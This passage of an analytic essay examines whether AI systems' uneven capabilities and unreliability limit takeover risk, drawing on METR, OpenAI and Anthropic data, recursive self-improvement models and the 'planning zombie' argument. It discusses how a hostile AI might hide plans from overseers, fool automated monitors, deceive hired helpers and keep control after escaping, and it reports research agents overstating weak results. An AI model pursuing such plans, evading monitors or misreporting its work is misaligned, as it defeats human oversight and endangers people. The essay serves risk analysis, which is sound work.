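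That is evidence against one part of MIRI's argument, which expects a powerful AI to pursue its goals persistently. But incoherence measures what share of a model's errors are inconsistent, not how many errors it makes. A model could fail much less often than its predecessor and still have a higher incoherence score, because it had eliminated most of its consistent errors. Its behaviour on the tasks where it succeeds could be entirely purposeful.

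Incoherence also makes repetition more useful. Random errors tend to cancel out when several copies do the same work and compare results. If each of five copies is right 80% of the time, independently, a majority of them will be right 94% of the time. A vote won't remove a consistent error, because all five copies will make it. An incoherent AI might therefore do very badly at a plan that allows only one attempt but quite well at one that allows many.

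### Checking the work and dividing it up

An AI needn't start again from the beginning after every mistake. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in time horizons largely to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. In Ord's model, suppose an agent catches and repairs a share $c$ of the errors that would otherwise be fatal. Its success rate becomes

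$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(1-c)\,t/h}.$$

An agent with a 16-hour half-life that catches half of these errors has a 3% chance of completing the 160-hour task. If it catches 90%, it has a 50% chance, as though its half-life were 160 hours. A modest improvement in checking can therefore raise the success rate as much as several generations of progress in avoiding errors. But a model that checks its own work may miss the errors it tends to make, and some repairs cause new errors.

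Checking is much more effective when the task is divided into pieces. If the agent splits the 160 hours into ten 16-hour pieces and can tell whether each one worked, it needs about two attempts per piece, or around 320 hours in total. Repeating the whole task would take 113,600 hours to give it an even chance of success. With 160 one-hour pieces, it would succeed at each about 96% of the time. One retry for each failed piece would give it a 75% chance of finishing the whole task, and two would give it about 99%.

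Dividing a task into pieces without checking them doesn't help in this model, because the chance of completing all the pieces the first time is still 1 in 1,024. Some pieces are also easier to check than others. An agent can usually tell whether it has logged in to a server, but it may have no way of telling whether the official it has been emailing has become suspicious. By the time it finds out, it is too late to redo the email.

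METR's long tasks are hard to divide into shorter ones. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A short horizon therefore doesn't prevent an AI from completing a large project made up of independent pieces.

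### What different plans need

| What the plan needs | Example | Effect of unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| One uninterrupted run | Hiding an aim from overseers for a year | Any serious mistake can end the plan |
| Many cheap attempts | Searching widely used software for flaws | Small, because failures cost little |
| Many short tasks joined together | Earning money online to rent computers | Depends on checking and on how the pieces fit together |

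Unreliability protects people most against the first kind of plan. An AI with a 40-hour half-life has about a one in a million billion chance of completing a 2,000-hour plan without a fatal error. That figure assumes the AI can't recover from errors, so it is far too reassuring as a forecast, but it does show that the AI would need excellent error recovery to succeed.

In the second kind, the time horizon matters only for a single attempt. The intrusion argument is of this kind when any hospital would do as a target.

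Karnofsky's workforce of AI copies mostly needs the third kind. Selling software and answering customers' emails divide well into short tasks. Deciding which businesses to enter, or noticing that the scheme has attracted an investigator, is harder to divide, and nobody can quickly check the answer. An organisation made of copies could be productive for months and still fail because none of them could manage the whole operation.

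Real plans mix all three. An AI might search for a software flaw through thousands of attempts that each take little effort, use the flaw in an attack made up of short tasks, and then have to keep uninterrupted control of what it had seized. The 32-step attack on a simulated network and the break-in at Hugging Face mainly tested the first two stages.

### How reliable agents are in real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten humanity. He quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: computers score the results, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish mistakes. His conclusion seems too strong, since METR also found fast growth in other fields, but these differences especially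 weaken takeover arguments, because an AI fighting for control would face opponents, have limited money and computers, and make mistakes it couldn't undo.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that its staff gave to agents. A hostile AI working in secret wouldn't get this help, at least not from someone who understood what it was doing. The figure is approximate because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the results and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

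In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update gave success rates for agents working alone:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much lower than METR's results would suggest for models of the same period. With a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 46% on the shorter tasks implies about 21% on the longer ones. The actual figure was 35%, so success fell more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts, as it does in METR's data.

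The same model implies that the agents' half-life in this work rose from roughly 1.5–2 hours in March to 3–4 hours in October. That is a doubling in seven months, about half the speed of METR's latest trend. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) mentions OpenAI's warning that the mix of tasks may have changed. If researchers give harder work to better agents, these figures understate the progress.

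Success also varied by the kind of work. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 72% at answering technical questions, 35% at launching training runs, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. All of this was computer work inside a single company, so capabilities are uneven even within AI research, where models are often said to be strongest.

Naam uses the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. Dividing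 Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes by ten gives about 19 minutes, close to his OpenAI figure. The newer models that OpenAI used in October should have done better than that, so some of the gap is probably real.

Which measure is more useful depends on the plan. An AI that has broken into a company is a newcomer there, so METR's timings are a reasonable guide to what it could do. They are less useful for an AI trying to sabotage its own developer's research, because it would be up against people who know the systems well.

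### Are uneven systems less likely to escape control?

Morris and colleagues suggest that highly jagged systems arguably pose a lower risk of autonomous loss of control than smooth ones, because they would still need people to cover their gaps and people would probably oversee them more closely.

Whether an uneven system is less dangerous than an even one depends on what the two have in common. If they have the same average ability, the uneven system is less likely to complete a chain of steps. In the earlier example, it had a 5% chance and the even system had 31%. If they are equally good at their best skill, the even system is at least as good at everything, so it is more dangerous. But if they are equally bad at their worst skill, the uneven system is more dangerous. For example, a system that is brilliant at hacking and poor at everything else is more dangerous than one that is poor at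 everything, including hacking.

The last comparison matters most to a developer deciding whether to train a model further in its strongest field, because that training makes the model more uneven without making it safer.

It also matters which abilities are weak. A model that can't stay on course for a month will struggle with a plan that needs one uninterrupted run, but a model whose main weakness is visual puzzles might not. Even the first model could escape control for a while. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were individually unreliable, but they needed only days and could share what they learned from failed attempts. Poor reliability over long periods would hurt an AI most if it tried to escape control permanently, because it would have to keep its computers running and its opponents out for years.

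The prediction about closer oversight fits OpenAI's figures badly. Its agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempt alone, yet by mid-October more than two-thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. For each researcher, agents now work a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per day, up from 0.5. OpenAI has strengthened its automated monitoring since July, but each researcher now has far less time to watch any one agent. A system's weaknesses may make people want to supervise it, but people are also tempted to run many more copies of a system that is cheap and often succeeds.

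Morris and colleagues acknowledge a different danger from uneven systems, which they call the "Golem Problem." A system with superhuman ability in a narrow field may lack the common sense to use it safely. It might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences, or someone might misuse it. Neither case requires the AI to carry out a long plan. An agent that manages a chemical plant well for weeks and then does something senseless could kill people without trying to escape human control.

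## Whether strengths can remove or cover weaknesses

An AI may be able to remove its weaknesses or work around them. If it is good enough at AI research, it might build a successor that lacks them. It might also get a tool, another model or a person to do what it can't. Either way, a narrow lead could become a broad one, and an argument that needs broad ability could come to apply to a system that began with one or two great strengths.

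### Building a successor without the gaps

Bostrom singles out skill at AI research because, he argues, an AI that has it can keep improving itself until it acquires the other superpowers he describes.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expresses the idea behind Good's intelligence explosion as a simple equation:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC$$

Here $C$ is an AI's ability at AI research and $k$ sets how quickly that ability improves itself, so the ability grows exponentially. If $k$ is 0.7 per year, ability doubles about once a year and is roughly a thousand times greater after ten years. Lermen says the model assumes automated researchers can overcome obstacles such as slow experiments, limited data and diminishing returns to new ideas. Applying the model to an uneven AI raises a further difficulty, because $C$ measures only research ability and the equation doesn't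 make other abilities grow with it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. Whether progress in algorithms is self-reinforcing depends only on the narrow abilities. A company's models could therefore get better at designing algorithms at an increasing rate while their ability to run a factory hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Bostrom's claim needs some further step by which gains in narrow abilities spread to broad ones.

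### Practice that a data centre can't provide

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this step would be slow. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that a data centre full of brilliant AIs, cut off from the economy, would then quickly become good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

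Reed says that models get good at what they can practise, and that programming is unusual because the text programmers leave online is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job step by step. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes. (GitHub is a public store of computer code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a young company.) Making models learn more from each example wouldn't help with a job that has no examples to learn from.

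Reed sees two problems with simulated practice. First, the automated researchers would have to judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and automatic graders are already too generous. He reports that on SWE-bench, a programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions AI graders accept. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act, such as what customers will pay for a product nobody has sold before. Reed compares his isolated superintelligence to himself preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans for weeks, but within five minutes of play his plans have almost nothing to do with the game.

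Reed probably overstates how closely practice must match the task. A founder raising a Series B for the first time has never practised it, but may succeed thanks to related experience. So a lot depends on how well AI training carries over from one task to another. Reed sees little sign of such carry-over, since AI companies still buy practice environments that each take an engineer about a week to build and fix a single observed failure. But he wrote in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. That result suggests that training carries over better than he thought, at least to problems with a definite goal.

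The best reply to Reed is Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might find a way to learn from very few examples and to keep updating itself while in use. It then wouldn't need to practise negotiation in the data centre, because it could learn quickly once it started negotiating.

Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This seems weaker than the rest of his case, because a data centre can supply thousands of games, programs and mathematical problems. Evolution, which he cites as support, also gave humans the ability to learn chess and calculus although no early human practised either. But even if Reed is wrong here, the researchers would produce a fast learner, not an expert. The AI would still have to make its beginner's mistakes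 at negotiating or commanding an army in the real world, where people might notice them.

Some dangerous skills depend less on the outside world. An AI can practise hacking all day on copies of real software. AI companies also don't isolate their models, so everyday use supplies some of the practice that Reed says is missing. He expects very capable AI to arrive through that kind of use. That is a reason to expect broad ability to come slowly and in public, but not a reason to doubt that it will come.

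### When one part of the work stays slow

Unevenness can also hold back AI research itself. If a share $f$ of the work runs $s$ times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of it 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days, but the rest still takes 10, so the whole project takes 10.9 days and is about nine times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so it could never be more than ten times faster.

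| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share runs 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports, for example, that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a post from the time of GPT-4, notes that AI researchers have to wait for expensive training runs, just as a crane operator can't work faster than the crane.

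Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to algorithms. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI reduces one's use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", which stall when the components that AI can't improve start to dominate.

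When an uneven AI works on improving itself, the slowest part is likely to be whatever it is bad at, so its weaknesses limit how quickly it can remove them. But Morris and colleagues point out that engineering has been a major bottleneck in AI research, so a model that is excellent at programming could speed up the research considerably without having good ideas of its own. How much it helps depends on how well its strengths match the bottlenecks.

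The formula is only partly reassuring, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. The formula also holds only if the slow work has to be done. A company in a hurry could review its code less carefully, which would remove both the bottleneck and a safeguard.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, so most of the evidence comes from AI companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a human supervises. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

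Anthropic produced this rating itself, from internal messages and other documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes the company's caveats, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The figure also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would run only 1.35 times faster. The true gain is probably larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

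METR tried to measure that gain from inside the company between August and October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which worked mainly as an assistant to human researchers. It cautioned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. The result is therefore stronger evidence of faster progress on such tasks than of faster progress across all domains.

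thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the findings as showing no clear bottleneck, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI without people) less than a year away. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. As thezvi concedes, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for this question.

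Progress can also speed up without becoming self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that progress amplifies itself only if the feedback from better AI outpaces the growing difficulty of research, and that rapid progress can have other causes. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, to reach this threshold, each extra point on an AI capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

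Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's staff went from getting little clear benefit from Claude to saying it made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

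A survey at OpenAI suggests a more modest benefit. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If a team with agents and 60% of its people could do as much as the full team without agents, the agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is rough because the researchers were guessing, and because a team that could choose whom to lose would lose less than 40% of its output.

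In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether AI can do the kind of research that would remove its own weaknesses, which none of these figures shows. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

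The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

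The study is small, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question, and newer models may do better. But the failures matter for the reply to Reed, which depends on an AI making a major discovery about learning. Such a discovery would presumably require the abilities these agents lacked, such as recognising that an approach has failed and finding a better one.

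### A successor with other aims

A company can fix its model's weaknesses openly, but a hostile AI improving itself for its own purposes would have to hide the work. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and Mint reports that every action they took first passed through an automated monitor. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People look at about 50 of those, so a hostile AI would mostly have to fool other AIs.

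The AI would also have to make its successor share its goals. Lermen argues that automation favours capabilities research over alignment research, which tries to make an AI's aims and conduct match what its makers intend, because gains in capability are easier to measure. An AI could then be very good at making systems more capable but no better than its developers at controlling those systems' goals. An AI that understood this might decide not to build a successor, while one that didn't could create something dangerous both to people and to its own plans.

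### Tools, other models and hired help

Getting help is usually quicker than building a successor. Morris and colleagues note that calculators, search engines and other tools can substantially change what people and models can do, so a model with tools may have quite different strengths and weaknesses from the same model without them. Tools work best for narrow, well-defined gaps, such as a model's inability to hear.

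Poor judgement is much harder to cover. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to send drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the agent's own AI review never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems human reviewers later found. The agents couldn't use this good advice well, and mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on.

A model brought in to help may have the same weakness. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had nearly all the same failures as Anthropic's model. People are more likely to have the missing abilities, and they can do physical work. An AI could hire a courier or a laboratory technician who thought the job was ordinary.

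Human helpers slow a plan down, by the same arithmetic as in research. If people do 10% of a plan at ordinary speed and the AI does the rest 100 times faster than people could, the whole plan runs only about nine times faster than if people did all of it. In a cyberattack, waiting a few hours for a helper could give the defenders time to respond.

Helpers also make a plan harder to keep secret. If a plan needs 20 people and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 36%. With 50 people it is about 8%. The AI could make each helper less likely to become suspicious by dividing the work so that nobody saw its purpose. But it would then probably need more helpers, and it would have to plan the division and check that the pieces fitted together, which an AI that is bad at planning would struggle to do. It also couldn't get much strategic advice from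 people it was deceiving, since they wouldn't know what the strategy was for.

### When a person supplies the strategy

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI focuses on systems that are highly capable at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do. According to the "planning zombie" argument, this combination is dangerous even if the AI doesn't have all three properties itself, because a willing human partner can supply the planning and the understanding of power. A planning zombie is an AI that can carry out sophisticated work but has no strategy of its own. The name adapts a term from philosophy, where a "zombie" is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences.

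The argument modifies Bostrom's story of an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into them. In the new version, the AI is extraordinarily good at the tasks it is given but wouldn't think of seizing power. A person who wants power writes the plans, decides at each critical moment whether to act or wait, hides the operation and runs more copies of the AI. Nearly everyone else could end up as powerless as in the original story. This kind of catastrophe could also come sooner, because the AI needs fewer abilities.

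Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, shows that a sophisticated tool can do serious damage without any strategic ability. The worm had no aims of its own, and the attack required years of human planning and detailed intelligence. But it damaged one kind of equipment and gave the attackers no lasting control over Iran, so it is weak evidence that a person with a more powerful tool could take over a country.

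A human partner also limits how much the AI can do, because one person can direct only so many operations at once, and a larger group has more members who might reveal the plan. The partner provides only human-level strategy, which the AI's opponents have too. Any advantage would have to come from the AI's own strengths, and the opponents might have similar AI.

The person and the AI together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, and one objection correctly points out that the argument only changes which of them has each property. That change matters in practice because police can arrest a person and a company can cut off a customer's access, but neither measure works against an AI that has harmful aims of its own.

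Whether a plan counts as AI takeover or misuse depends on whose aim it serves. A useful test is whether the plan would stop if the person involved changed their mind. If it would, the person is using the AI, as when a dictator uses it to spy on rivals. If the AI would carry on without the person, or manipulate them into continuing, it has an aim of its own and the person is only a helper. A plan that relies on a deceived laboratory technician is therefore still an AI takeover, while the planning zombie is a case of misuse because it has no reason to continue once its user stops.

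Some cases are harder to classify. In Sotala's scenario, a company follows its strategy AI's advice until nobody can stop it. The classification depends on whether the advice serves the company's aims or the AI's, and the executives might not know which. It can also change over time if someone who starts out in charge leaves more and more decisions to the AI.

A hostile AI that was poor at strategy could look for a partner who knew its aim and wanted something in return. The partner would cover this weakness but expose the AI to serious risk, because the partner could demand more, report the plan, or wait until the AI had done the difficult part and then try to switch it off. The AI might not foresee such a betrayal, since it would lack the same strategic skill it needed the partner to provide.
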